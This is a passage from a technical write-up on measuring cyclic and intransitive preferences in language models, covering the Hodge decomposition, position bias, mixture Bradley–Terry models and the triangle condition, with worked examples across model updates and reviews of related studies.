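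The top cycle can be too large to be informative when there are many items and many near-even pairs. Phung and Hamel combined ten noisy rankings of 500 items, and at one of their higher noise levels, the largest group they could not divide into ordered blocks averaged 484 items. In such cases the uncovered set is the better choice, since it is never larger than the top cycle.

### Which to report

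For a single ranking, the weighted Kemeny order is the best choice, because a near-even pair has little influence on it. The Slater method gives a 55% preference for autonomy over honesty the same weight as an 85% preference for honesty over care. The Copeland method does the same, but its counts are easy to check by hand and are a reasonable first look as long as the report leaves ties unbroken.

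The Kemeny order also has a statistical justification, because if a model has one true order and each choice follows it with the same probability, the Kemeny order is the most likely true order given the data. But the checks on update 1 showed that its cycle is probably real. If so, the model has no true order, and the Kemeny order is only a summary. The researcher should therefore print the order together with the preferences it contradicts. For update 1, the entry would be "honesty, care, autonomy, fairness, except that autonomy beats honesty 55% of the time". Without the exception, the entry would be the same as the baseline's.

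The top set is worth reporting alongside the ranking because it shows the change that the Kemeny order and the Borda and Bradley–Terry scores all miss. Like the Kemeny distance, it needs a measure of uncertainty. In a bootstrap of update 1's choices, about 80% of resamples give a top cycle of honesty, care and autonomy, and 13% give honesty alone.

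## Splitting preferences into a transitive and a cyclic part

The top set shows that update 1 contains a cycle, and the Hodge decomposition measures how much of the model's preferences consists of loops. It splits the margins into a transitive part, which comes from one score per item, and a cyclic part, which consists only of loops. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) brought the method from geometry to ranking problems. For a complete table of pairwise choices, computing the decomposition takes only averages and squares.

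### Fitting the scores

If a model's preferences came from scores alone, the margin of i over j would equal the score gap s_i − s_j for every pair. Real margins rarely fit exactly, so the method looks for the scores that come closest, meaning those with the smallest sum of squared errors:

Σ ( m_ij − (s_i − s_j) )², summed over the pairs.

Only the gaps matter, so the scores can be shifted to add up to zero.

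To find the best score for honesty, hold the other scores fixed. Each comparison with another value j then suggests a score for honesty, s_j + m_ij, where i is honesty. The number with the smallest total squared distance from several suggestions is their average. At the best fit, every item's score must therefore be the average of its K − 1 suggestions:

(K − 1) s_i = Σ_j ( s_j + m_ij ).

All the scores add up to zero, so the other items' scores add up to −s_i. Moving that term to the left gives

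s_i = (1/K) Σ_j m_ij.

An item's score is its average margin over all K items, including a margin of zero against itself, so the divisor is K rather than K − 1.

In the baseline, honesty has margins of 0.3 over care, 0.3 over autonomy and 0.6 over fairness, so its score is 1.2/4 = 0.3. Care scores 0.1, autonomy −0.1 and fairness −0.3. With four items, each score is 1.5 times the difference between the item's Borda score and 50%. Update 1 has the same Borda scores as the baseline, so it also has the same scores here.

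### What the scores leave over

Subtracting the score gap from each margin leaves a remainder, and the remainders make up the cyclic part.

| | Score gap (both versions) | Baseline margin | Baseline remainder | Update 1 margin | Update 1 remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over care | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Care over autonomy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Honesty over autonomy | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
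| Honesty over fairness | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Care over fairness | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Autonomy over fairness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each item's remainders add up to zero, because its score gaps and its margins both add up to K times its score. In update 1, for example, honesty has a remainder of 0.5 against care and −0.5 against autonomy. The remainders therefore give no item an overall advantage. Only loops add up to zero for every item in this way. The zero sums also make the split unique, because the sums of the margins then determine the scores, and the scores determine the remainders.

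The squared margins, summed over all pairs, also equal the sum of the squared score gaps plus the sum of the squared remainders. Each squared margin is the squared gap plus the squared remainder plus twice the product of the gap and the remainder. When we add up these products over all pairs and group them by item, each item's score is multiplied by the sum of that item's remainders, which is zero, so the products cancel.

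In the baseline, the squared gaps add up to 0.80 and the squared remainders to 0.03, for a total of 0.83. The cyclic share, which Jiang and colleagues call the cyclicity ratio, is 0.03/0.83 = 3.6%. In update 1, the transitive part is still 0.80, but the cyclic part is 0.75, so the share is 48%.

### Curl

The curl of a triad is the sum of its margins around the loop:

curl(i, j, k) = m_ij + m_jk + m_ki.

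Score gaps sum to zero around a loop, so the curl depends only on the remainders. For honesty, care and autonomy, the curl is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3 in the baseline and 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.5 in update 1. Reversing the direction of the loop changes only the curl's sign.

Jiang and colleagues describe the curl as an extension of Kendall and Babington Smith's count of circular triads. If every margin were 1 or −1, the absolute value of a triad's curl would be 3 if the triad were circular and 1 otherwise. With margins that vary in size, the curl also measures the loop's strength.

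If the table is complete, the curls determine the entire cyclic part. A pair's remainder is the sum of the curls of every triad that contains it, divided by K. For honesty over care in update 1, the curl is 1.5 for the triad with autonomy and 0.5 for the triad with fairness, so the remainder is 2.0/4 = 0.5. The squared curls of all triads add up to K times the cyclic size. In update 1, one squared curl is 2.25 and the other three are 0.25 each, so they add up to 3.0 and the cyclic size is 3.0/4 = 0.75. A researcher can therefore check the cyclic size without fitting any scores.

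K values have K(K − 1)/2 pairwise margins. The transitive part has K − 1 degrees of freedom, because the last score follows from the others, and the cyclic part has the remaining (K − 1)(K − 2)/2. With four values, each part has three. With 50, the transitive part has 49 and the cyclic part has 1,176, so most of the sampling noise ends up in the cyclic part. This matters when the cyclic share is used as a sign of drift.

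There are more triads than dimensions in the cyclic part, so the triads' curls are not independent. Singh and Davidov point out that a loop through three items is always a combination of the three loops that each connect two of those items with a fourth. In the baseline, the curl of honesty, care and autonomy is 0.3. The three triads that include fairness each have a curl of 0.1 when taken in matching directions, and these add up to the same 0.3.

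### When pairs are missing

The formula for the scores needs a complete table with the same number of choices for every pair. If some pairs have more choices than others, the researcher weights each squared error by the number of choices behind it and solves K linear equations. A laptop does this almost instantly, even for hundreds of items.

Missing pairs also create a kind of loop that curl can't detect. Suppose a researcher asked about only four pairs of values in update 1: honesty–care, care–autonomy, autonomy–fairness and fairness–honesty. No triad then has all three of its pairs, so no curl can be computed. The margins around the square are still inconsistent, because they sum to 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.0 instead of zero. This inconsistency is the harmonic part, the portion of the cyclic part that has zero curl on every complete triad but does not sum to zero around a longer loop.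 Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with six items whose triads are all consistent, although the loop through all six is not.

In this example the least-squares fit spreads the inconsistency over the four pairs, leaving a remainder of 0.25 on each. The cyclic share falls from 48% to 18%. The scores also change, so fairness now ranks slightly above autonomy, even though autonomy wins 60% of their direct choices. If the researcher had left out only the honesty–autonomy pair, there would be no harmonic part, because the triads honesty–care–fairness and care–autonomy–fairness would be complete and together fill the loop.

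Jiang and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Kahle for the case where the compared pairs are picked at random. When few pairs are compared, the harmonic part is almost always absent because the pairs form no loops. It appears as the share of compared pairs grows, then disappears again once there are enough pairs to break every loop into complete triads.

A large harmonic part casts doubt on a whole ranking. If the harmonic part is small and the curl part is large, the ranking is still reliable for items far apart, but not for items ranked close together. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this second case with gourmets who can't agree on an order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

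In *Who's Number 1?*, Austin ranked 120 American college football teams from the 683 games of the 2010 regular season, in which most pairs of teams never met. Squaring the sizes he reports gives 48% of the whole for the transitive part, 42% for the curl part and 10% for the harmonic part. He takes the modest harmonic part as grounds for some confidence in the ranking, which put Oklahoma, with two losses, above the undefeated Texas Christian. However, he counted each win as 1, whatever the score, so all 965 complete triads have a non-zero curl, though only 122 are circular. Much of the 42% comes from this scoring and would be there even if the teams had a perfect order.

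### Splitting the change between two versions

Each score is an average of margins, so subtracting the old version's margins from the new version's also subtracts the old scores from the new ones. If we split the resulting margins, the transitive part gives the change in the scores and the cyclic part gives the change in the remainders.

From the baseline to update 1, the margins of honesty over care and care over autonomy each rise by 0.4, and the margin of honesty over autonomy falls by 0.4. Each value's changes add up to zero, so the change is purely cyclic, with a squared size of 3 × 0.16 = 0.48. Purely cyclic changes don't affect Borda scores.

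Update 2 halves every score, so honesty goes from 0.3 to 0.15 and care from 0.1 to 0.05. The remainders do not change, so the change is purely transitive, with a size of 0.20. Update 3 flips the sign of every baseline score and also leaves the remainders unchanged, so this change is purely transitive too, with a size of 3.20.

| | Baseline | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive size | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
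| Cyclic size | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Cyclic share | 3.6% | 48% | 13% | 3.6% |
| Transitive change from the baseline | – | 0 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| Cyclic change from the baseline | – | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing only the sizes would miss update 3, which reverses every preference and so leaves the transitive size, cyclic size and share unchanged. It would also overstate update 1, which raises the cyclic size by 0.72 although the change itself has a size of 0.48. The researcher therefore has to subtract the margins first and then square the differences.

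The cyclic share can also rise when the loops stay the same. Update 2 has the same loops as the baseline, but its share is 13%, more than three times the baseline's, because the preferences that support the ranking became weaker. A report should give the sizes of the transitive and cyclic parts along with the share.

Most real updates will change both parts. For example, from update 1 to update 2, the transitive change is 0.20 and the cyclic change is 0.48. With 100 choices per pair, chance would produce a total change of about 0.1 between two runs of an unchanged model, split roughly equally between the two parts.

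### Why a cyclic part need not produce a cycle

The baseline preferences have a cyclic part but do not form a cycle. The remainder reverses a preference only where it opposes the score gap and is larger in size than the gap. In the baseline, the remainder of −0.1 between honesty and autonomy opposes a gap of 0.4, so honesty still wins. In update 1, the remainder is −0.5, and autonomy wins.

Singh and Davidov's thresholds for three evenly spaced items correspond to fixed cyclic shares. If the order has weight α and the loop weight β, the squared margins of the order add up to 6α² and those of the loop to 3β², so the share is

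β² / ( 2α² + β² ).

Strong transitivity fails when β exceeds α/2, which corresponds to a cyclic share of 11%. A cycle appears only when β exceeds 2α, a cyclic share of 67%. Preferences among three evenly spaced items can therefore be more than half cyclic and still form a consistent ranking.

The same percentages don't apply to other tables. Update 1 has a cycle with a cyclic share of 48%, because the clear defeats of fairness add to the transitive part without affecting the loop. The share can be far smaller if the items in the cycle are nearly tied. Suppose honesty, care and autonomy beat each other in a loop with 52% each, and all three beat fairness 90% of the time. The cyclic part is then only 0.25% of the whole, but the majority relation still contains a cycle. The cyclic share measures how strong the loops are relative to everything else, while the count of circular triads shows whether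 they changed any winners.

To find the pairs where a loop matters, Jiang and colleagues divide the curl of a triad by three times the score gap of one of its pairs. With only three items, a pair's remainder is one third of the curl, so a ratio above 1 means that the remainder is larger than the gap. Ignoring the sign, the ratio for honesty and autonomy is 0.25 in the baseline and 1.25 in update 1. The sign is worth keeping because it shows whether the loop adds to the gap or works against it. For honesty and care in update 1, the ratio is 2.5 and the loop strengthens honesty's lead.

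In a test with six films from the Netflix ratings, only two ratios were above 1 in absolute value. Both involved *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order also changed between ranking methods. The two films' scores differed by about 0.004, so even a tiny loop would have produced a high ratio. The difference may have been too small to detect in these data.

Singh and Davidov's analysis of English football also includes a loop that does not make the preferences cyclic. They used the difference in expected goals, a measure of the quality of each team's chances, for all 380 Premier League matches of the 2022–23 season, and found three triads with a cyclic component. The fitted preferences form a cycle in two of them (Aston Villa, Brighton and West Ham; Chelsea, Liverpool and Manchester United). In the third (Leeds, Leicester and Manchester City), the loop adds 1.07 goals for Leicester against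 City, but City's score is 1.48 higher than Leicester's, so City remains the favourite and the three teams keep a consistent order.

### Margins or log-odds

All these figures use margins. The same arithmetic works on log-odds, the scale of the Bradley–Terry model, but preferences with no cyclic part on one scale will usually have one on the other.

Suppose three items have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are 1 for the first item over the second, 1 for the second over the third and 2 for the first over the third, so the curl is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The corresponding win rates are 73%, 73% and 88%. Their margins are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which give a curl of 0.16 even though the process that generated the choices contains no cycle. This curl appears because margins can't exceed 1, so larger log-odds are compressed more.

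The effect is less than 1% of the whole in this case, but it grows as the model becomes more decisive. If a model follows a perfect ranking and picks the higher item every time, all its margins are 1 or −1, and the cyclic share is

(K − 2) / (3K).

That is 17% for four items and 32% for 50. An update that only made a model more certain of its ranking could therefore raise its cyclic share from almost nothing to nearly a third. Researchers who work with lopsided choices should compare the cyclic share with the figure for their number of items before attributing it to cycles.

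Log-odds do not have this ceiling, but they are infinite when a model picks the same item every time. The usual fix is to add a small constant to both win counts, but the result depends on the constant. A pair with 100 wins out of 100 has log-odds of 5.3 with half a win added to each side and 4.6 with a whole win added. Log-odds also magnify noise at the extremes. Going from 98 wins to 99 changes them by 0.7, as much as going from 50 to 67. If many pairs are unanimous, a few chance answers could determine the split.

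The two scales agree well when win rates are moderate. On log-odds, the cyclic share is 3.5% for the baseline, 13% for update 2 and 51% for update 1, and 99% of the change from the baseline to update 1 is cyclic. Margins are the safer default because they are defined for every pair and limit the effect of a single answer. Log-odds are a good check if no win rate is close to 0 or 100%. The scale must be the same for both versions.

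There is little evidence on how much the choice of scale matters in practice. For the six films, Jiang and colleagues report a cyclic share of 0.30 with margins and 0.77 with average differences in star ratings. They also report 1.15 for a third scale, based on ratios of ratings, but a share can't exceed 1, so there is little reason to trust that table. They left out log-odds because the results were poor.

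### A separate term for position bias

A model's tendency to pick the first option is neither a ranking of values nor a loop among them, so it belongs in a term of its own. To estimate it, the researcher needs to keep the two presentation orders apart. Let t_ij be the margin of i over j when i comes first in the prompt. The table of these numbers is not symmetric, because t_ij and t_ji come from different prompts. Jiang and colleagues use the standard fact that any square table is the sum of two parts, one that changes sign when i and j swap and one that does not:

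m_ij = ( t_ij − t_ji ) / 2 and b_ij = ( t_ij + t_ji ) / 2.

The Hodge decomposition splits m_ij, the ordinary margin over both presentation orders. The term b_ij is the advantage of being presented first in that pair. The authors discard b_ij because their ratings have no presentation order, but a comparison of language models can keep it.

Suppose update 1 chose honesty over autonomy 60% of the time when honesty came first and 30% when it came second, which averages to the 45% in the table. Then t_ij is 0.2 for honesty first and 0.4 for autonomy first, so the margin is −0.1 and the position term is 0.3. In the dilemma on which Claude Opus 4.8 always answered "B", the margin is 0 and the position term is −1, whereas an indifferent model would have 0 for both. The squared sizes of the margin and position parts also add up, so the researcher can report position bias as a third share alongside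 the transitive and cyclic shares.

If each pair appears in only one order, the position bias ends up in the transitive and cyclic parts. For example, if the values always appear in the order honesty, care, autonomy, fairness, a constant advantage of 0.1 for the first position adds 0.1 to all six margins. This is the same pattern as a perfect ranking. Five sixths of its squared size enters the transitive part as a false preference for values early in the list, and one sixth enters the cyclic part as a false loop.

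We can also compare two versions of a model on b_ij. If an update changes b_ij but not m_ij, it has changed how the model processes the prompt, but not its average choices between values. This holds exactly only on the margin scale.

### Finding the triads responsible

A developer who finds that 48% of an update's preferences are cyclic will want to know which values are involved. The curls are a poor way to identify them, because a loop in one triad produces curl in all the triads that share a pair with it. In update 1, even the three triads with fairness have non-zero curl.

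The goal is therefore to find the smallest set of triads whose loops add up to the cyclic part. Singh and Davidov call this a minimal model. For update 1, it contains only the triad of honesty, care and autonomy, with a strength of 0.5. Three loops through fairness would produce the same remainders, but they use more triads. The minimal model is unique if no two of its triads share more than one item. Otherwise, there may be several minimal models that fit the data equally well.

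Their search method first tests whether each pair's remainder differs from zero, correcting for the number of tests. It then counts how many of the three pairs in each triad have a significant remainder. The procedure fits the scores alone and tests whether they explain the margins. If they don't, it adds the triads with three significant pairs and tests again, then those with two, then those with one, and stops at the first model that fits. A final step can remove unnecessary triads.

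In update 1, a remainder has a standard error of at most about 0.07, so the three remainders of 0.5 are easily significant. All three belong to the triad of honesty, care and autonomy, and each of the other triads contains one of them. The scores alone don't fit, but adding the first triad accounts for what they leave over. In the baseline, the remainders of 0.1 are not significant, and the scores alone fit.

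Singh and Davidov tested the method on simulated data with known cyclic triads. With 20 items, 30 comparisons per pair and two cyclic triads, its squared error in estimating the preferences was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for a fit that was given the right triads, 6.6 for fitting scores alone and 6.3 for estimating each pair separately. The method got the direction of preference wrong for fewer than one of the 190 pairs on average, against about eight when each pair was estimated separately. The lasso, a regression technique that shrinks small effects to zero, selected about four times too many triads.

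Those simulations assume that only a few triads are responsible, which favours a method designed to find few. They also show that with few comparisons per pair, the search often misses the right triads even when a test can detect that the preferences are not transitive. The Premier League data have this problem, because each pair of teams plays only twice. No triad received more than one tick, the three reported triads are what remained of 54 candidates, and the lasso found none. The scores alone fit badly (p < 0.001), which is good evidence for a cyclic part in that season, but the evidence for those particular triads is weak.

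The method also assumes real-valued outcomes with the same variance for every pair. A forced choice has less variance when one item is strongly preferred, so a researcher would need to adjust the tests. Singh and Davidov suggest a version for binary choices that adds the loops to the log-odds of a Bradley–Terry model, but they leave the details to later work. A language model's cycles also may not come from a few triads. They could involve most of the items if they come from several consistent orderings mixed together.

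### A reward model that learns both parts

The Hodge decomposition describes only the items in the table. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained a model that predicts both parts for any text. It is a reward model, which learns from human comparisons which of two responses people prefer and then supplies the feedback for training a language model. Most reward models follow Bradley and Terry and give each response a single score r, so they cannot represent a loop. Huang and colleagues add a second term to the log-odds:

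log-odds(i over j) = r_i − r_j + v_i · W v_j.

Here v_i is a short list of numbers, two or four in the experiments, that the model produces for each response along with the score. The matrix W makes the term change sign when i and j swap. With two numbers, each response is a point on a circle, and the term is the sine of the angle between the two points, multiplied by a strength that depends on the prompt. Three responses spaced evenly around the circle therefore beat one another in a loop.

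The separate score r matters because some responses are simply better than others. Huang and colleagues prove that a model with only the second term can't represent some cases where one response beats every member of a cycle, however the points are arranged. Adding r fixes this, since a high enough score outweighs any cycle. On data built to contain a cycle of three responses and a fourth that beats them all, the combined model learned the pattern faster and more accurately than the second term alone.

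The gains on ordinary data are small. On RewardBench 2, which asks a reward model to pick the best of four responses, the version based on Gemma 2B scored 57.6%, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best model with only the second term. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 71.0% against 70.1% for Bradley–Terry, but did worse in mathematics. These results are weak evidence that human preferences contain cycles, because a single score per response is enough to pick the best of four, and the improvement may come from the model's extra flexibility.

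It is also unclear how well the model separates the two parts. The second term is purely cyclic only if the points average to zero. Otherwise, a response on the favourable side of the circle beats the others on average, and this advantage works like a score. Huang and colleagues checked the Gemma version and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is 0.53 from zero on a circle of radius 1. They acknowledge that the second term may therefore contain some transitive signal. To get a cyclic share from such a model, a researcher could use it to predict the log-odds for every pair in a fixed list of responses, then apply the Hodge decomposition to that table. This would move any score-like advantage in the second term into the transitive part.

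## Cycles that come from mixing several consistent orderings

The Hodge decomposition measures how much of a model's preferences consists of loops, but it doesn't explain where they come from. One explanation is that the model has several consistent orderings of its values and follows different ones in different answers. The win rates then average over these orderings, and an average of consistent orderings can contain a cycle.

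The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect for voters in 1785. Suppose a model follows the order honesty, care, autonomy in a third of its answers, the order care, autonomy, honesty in another third, and the order autonomy, honesty, care in the rest. Honesty is above care in the first and last orderings, so the model chooses honesty over care two thirds of the time. Likewise, it chooses care over autonomy and autonomy over honesty two thirds of the time. The majority preferences form a cycle, although every answer follows a consistent ordering.

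*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a more everyday example. A student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. Her choices form a cycle, and in each pair she picks the favored place two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place closest to that day's classroom. Ranking the places by distance from any one classroom can't produce a cycle, but her combined choices over the whole term do.

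Chawla and colleagues think language models may produce cycles by mixing several consistent orderings. Developers train them on text by millions of people with incompatible values, then on feedback from many annotators who may apply different standards. The researchers claim only that a model's choices look as if they came from several orderings, and do not specify the mechanism.

### The limit on what a mixture can produce

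Mixtures can't produce every cycle. Consider the three preferences in a loop: honesty over care, care over autonomy, and autonomy over honesty. A strict ordering agrees with one or two of them. It can't agree with all three, because that would be a cycle, or with none, because that would be the reverse cycle. If every answer comes from some strict ordering, the three win rates must therefore satisfy

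1 ≤ p_HC + p_CA + p_AH ≤ 2.

Here p_HC is the win rate of honesty over care, and the other terms are defined the same way. This is the triangle condition. Condorcet's example is at the upper limit, so when the three win rates in a loop are equal, a mixture can produce rates of at most 67%.

In update 1, the win rates are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.55. They add up to 2.25, which no mixture of strict orderings can produce. With 100 choices per pair, the sum has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the other three versions, the sum for this loop is 1.65, and the other triads also satisfy the condition. With up to five items, this guarantees that some mixture of strict orderings reproduces the whole table.

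The next table shows how the win rates among honesty, care and autonomy result from mixing four orderings. In the baseline, for example, honesty beats care only in the first ordering, which has a weight of 65%, so honesty's win rate against care is 65%.

| Weight of each ordering (%) | Baseline | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, care, autonomy | 65 | 45 | 55 | 25 |
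| Care, autonomy, honesty | 0 | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Autonomy, honesty, care | 0 | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Autonomy, care, honesty | 35 | −25 | 35 | 35 |

Update 1 would need a negative weight, which is impossible, and adding the two remaining orderings of the three values only makes that weight more negative. At least a quarter of Update 1's answers must come from something other than a fixed set of orderings. If a share c of the answers followed the complete loop, their sum would be 3 and the sum for the rest would be at most 2, so the total could not exceed 2 + c.

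This reasoning assumes that the weights are the same for every pair. But a question about honesty and care could bring out one ordering, and a question about autonomy and honesty another. If the weights can change with the question, any set of win rates is possible. Update 1's cycle therefore can't come from a fixed mixture, but it could still come from a mixture of consistent orderings whose weights depend on the pair. Another possibility is that the model judges each pair by a different consideration, which has also been proposed as a source of cycles in human choice.

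A table can pass the triangle condition and still have a cycle, as Condorcet's example does, and a table with no cycle can fail the condition. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. The majority order is A, B, C, yet the win rates around the loop add up to 2.1. If he were following a mixture of orderings, he would choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

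### The condition in studies of people and language models

Block and Marschak described choices as draws from a set of orderings in 1960, and by 1963 Morrison was recommending that researchers test the triangle condition alongside weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues later used the triangle condition to re-examine evidence of cyclic preferences in people and animals from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment with gambles and more than 20 other studies. They found violations about as often as their test's 5% false-alarm rate, so they concluded that the data were consistent with transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment.

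This conclusion depends on the amount of data. Tversky asked each participant about each pair 20 times, and with that few choices a test of a single triad would detect a loop as strong as update 1's less than half the time. The approach also assumes that people sample a new ordering for every choice. This assumption is easier to defend for a language model that receives each question in a new conversation. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts the approach with a rival method.

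Two studies have applied the mixture condition to language models. In one, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested 20 models on sets of five gambles, using the mixture condition as one of four standards of transitivity. They found substantial and systematic violations in many models.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, drawing the violations from seven principles such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. They used six sets of vignettes, graded by severity, in both presentation orders, which gave 12 tables per model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, so the tables contain no sampling noise. With seven items, the triangle condition is necessary but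 no longer sufficient, so they used a linear program to check whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible orderings would reproduce each table.

Only 13 of the 60 tables passed, while 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 passed on five tables each, Grok 4.1 Fast on three, and Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash on none. The test is strict when a model is decisive. If a model always picks A over B and B over C, it fails even if it picks A over C 99% of the time. The pass count doesn't show how many of the 47 failures were this small.

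Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 tables, and four of the five models passed, including Gemini. Those four averages also gave similar orderings, with physical care first and loyalty last. This agreement comes from averaging. If two tables each come from a mixture, their average does too, because it is a larger mixture. But two tables that both fail can have an average that passes. Suppose one wording of the questions gave update 1's win rates and another gave exactly opposite ones. The sums around the loop would be 2.25 and 0.75, which both break the condition, but the averaged win rates would all be 50% and would pass.

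Passing the test on pooled data is therefore weak evidence that a model draws on consistent orderings, but failing it is strong evidence that the model does not. Update 1's win rates fail even though they pool two presentation orders, so the model must fail in at least one of those orders alone.

### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

The triangle condition shows whether a mixture is possible, but not which orderings it contains. To estimate them, Chawla and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model. Their version has several components, each with its own score for every item. For each answer, the model picks a component at random according to the components' weights. It then either flips a fair coin or chooses by that component's scores. The coin is there because language models often decline to choose in hard cases, or state that they are picking at random. The win rate of i over j is

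p_ij = Σ_k w_k × [ α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(s_ik − s_jk)) ],

where w_k is the weight of component k, α_k is its share of coin flips, and s_ik is the score it gives item i.

A component is a noisy ordering, since its scores only make some wins more likely than others. But Bradley–Terry choices are equivalent to draws from strict orderings. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) precisely states this general property of models with random utilities. For example, a 50/50 choice is equivalent to an even mixture of an ordering and its reverse. The full model therefore always satisfies the triangle condition and can't reproduce update 1. The fitting software would still return components for update 1, so a researcher should check the triads first.

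The fit uses only the number of times each item beat each other item. It has no information about which answers came from the same component, so it has to infer the components from the pattern of win rates across pairs. With few items this is impossible. Four values give six win rates, while a model with two components has nine unknowns: three free scores and a coin share for each component, plus one weight. Several mixtures then fit equally well. Among honesty, care and autonomy, the baseline's win rates could come from a 65/35 mix of one ordering and its reverse, as in the table. They could also come from a mix of three orderings:

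- honesty, care, autonomy (30%)
- honesty, autonomy, care (35%)
- care, autonomy, honesty (35%)

One mixture describes a model with two opposed views, while the other puts honesty first in 65% of answers.

Chawla and colleagues allow up to five components and use a prior that favours a small number. With 50 items, there are 1,225 win rates for at most 254 unknowns. On simulated data with one, two, three or five components, the method recovered the scores almost perfectly for one component and somewhat less well for five, where most of the error was in the components with low weights. It failed when coin flips dominated the choices.

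### How many components the models have

Counting the components directly would give a component with a weight of 1% as much importance as one with 60%. Chawla and colleagues therefore report an effective number of components,

k_eff = exp( −Σ_k w_k log w_k ),

which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 2 if two components share it equally. Weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

The next table shows the results for the runaway-car dilemmas, which come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The last column is the median excess deficit from the strong-transitivity test with the prompt and presentation order fixed.

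| | Effective components | Excess deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.9 |
| Human participants | 2.57 | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 |

DeepSeek-R1's count is close to the maximum of five, so the true number could be higher. The count also falls in the range where the method was less accurate. The fit for Qwen 2.5 did not converge properly.

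In the human data, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over them, and the third has the remaining 15%. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Neither of Gemma 3's two components matches either of the two largest human ones. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models have a correlation of only 0.06, which a comparison of successive versions would count as a large change.

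Components don't always represent values, since DeepSeek-R1's confusion about the size of Denver also produces separate ones. Two of them, with weights of 29% and 12%, rank Denver third among the 50 cities, while the component with the largest weight ranks it 41st.

### Does the mixture explain the cycles?

The main evidence for the mixture is that it predicts unseen choices. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the mixture to four groups and predicted the win rates in the fifth. They did the same with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and with a single-component version of the mixture that includes coin flips. The mixture predicted at least as well as both in most combinations of AI model and task, and its advantage was largest on the runaway-car dilemmas and the isotope half-lives.

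The gains on jokes and city populations were small or absent. Chawla and colleagues explain this by saying the fits are close to a single component, but their counts don't support that. Five of the seven models have an effective component count of at least 1.6 on jokes, and four have a count above 2 on populations. On these tasks, the method finds several components that barely improve its predictions.

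The comparison also doesn't include a rival model that explains intransitivity another way. The utility model of Mazeika and colleagues, or a reward model with a cyclic term like that of Huang and colleagues, might have predicted the hidden pairs just as well. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence for the components independent of the fit, and that their data can't distinguish a mixture from noise correlated across comparisons.

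Gemma 4 is the clearest problem for this explanation. Its fit on the runaway-car dilemmas has one component, but its choices violate strong transitivity by 2.4 points or more in all eight combinations of prompt and order. Within a single component, the win rate always rises with the score gap, even with coin flips, so strong transitivity must hold. The fitted model therefore explains none of the excess. The same is true of seven other fits with an effective count of 1.00. One is OLMo 3 on half-lives, where its excess of 7.7 points is the largest the paper reports for any model.

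Across the seven models in the table, the rank correlation between the number of components and the excess is about −0.2, so the table shows no tendency for models with more components to break transitivity more. Seven models are too few to establish a relationship, however, and a mixture of many similar orderings can produce a smaller deficit than a mixture of two opposed ones.

There are several possible explanations for Gemma 4. It may judge some people in the dilemmas more erratically than others, as the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues allows. The deficit test may have given a false alarm. The fit is less likely to have merged a second ordering with the first, because in the simulations the method could separate two or three components even when their scores were similar. Gemma 4 may also compare different pairs on different grounds. Testing the triangle condition would help here,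 since a clear failure would rule out every fixed mixture and also the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues, which satisfies the moderate condition and therefore the triangle condition. Chawla and colleagues did not test the triangle condition.

### Comparing two versions by component

If a mixture fits well, a researcher can compare model versions one component at a time. Rank correlations are valid for these comparisons because each component is a consistent ordering, whereas the pooled preferences contain cycles.

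Chawla and colleagues show that comparing components as well as overall rankings can change the conclusion. On the runaway-car dilemmas, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 have similar overall rankings, but their components have little in common. Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS also have similar overall rankings, although some pairs of their components disagree. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS differ overall but have components that agree. This last result is weaker evidence, because these two models have about 20 pairs of components, and the best match among 20 will look good partly by chance. For Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, the overall and component comparisons agree.

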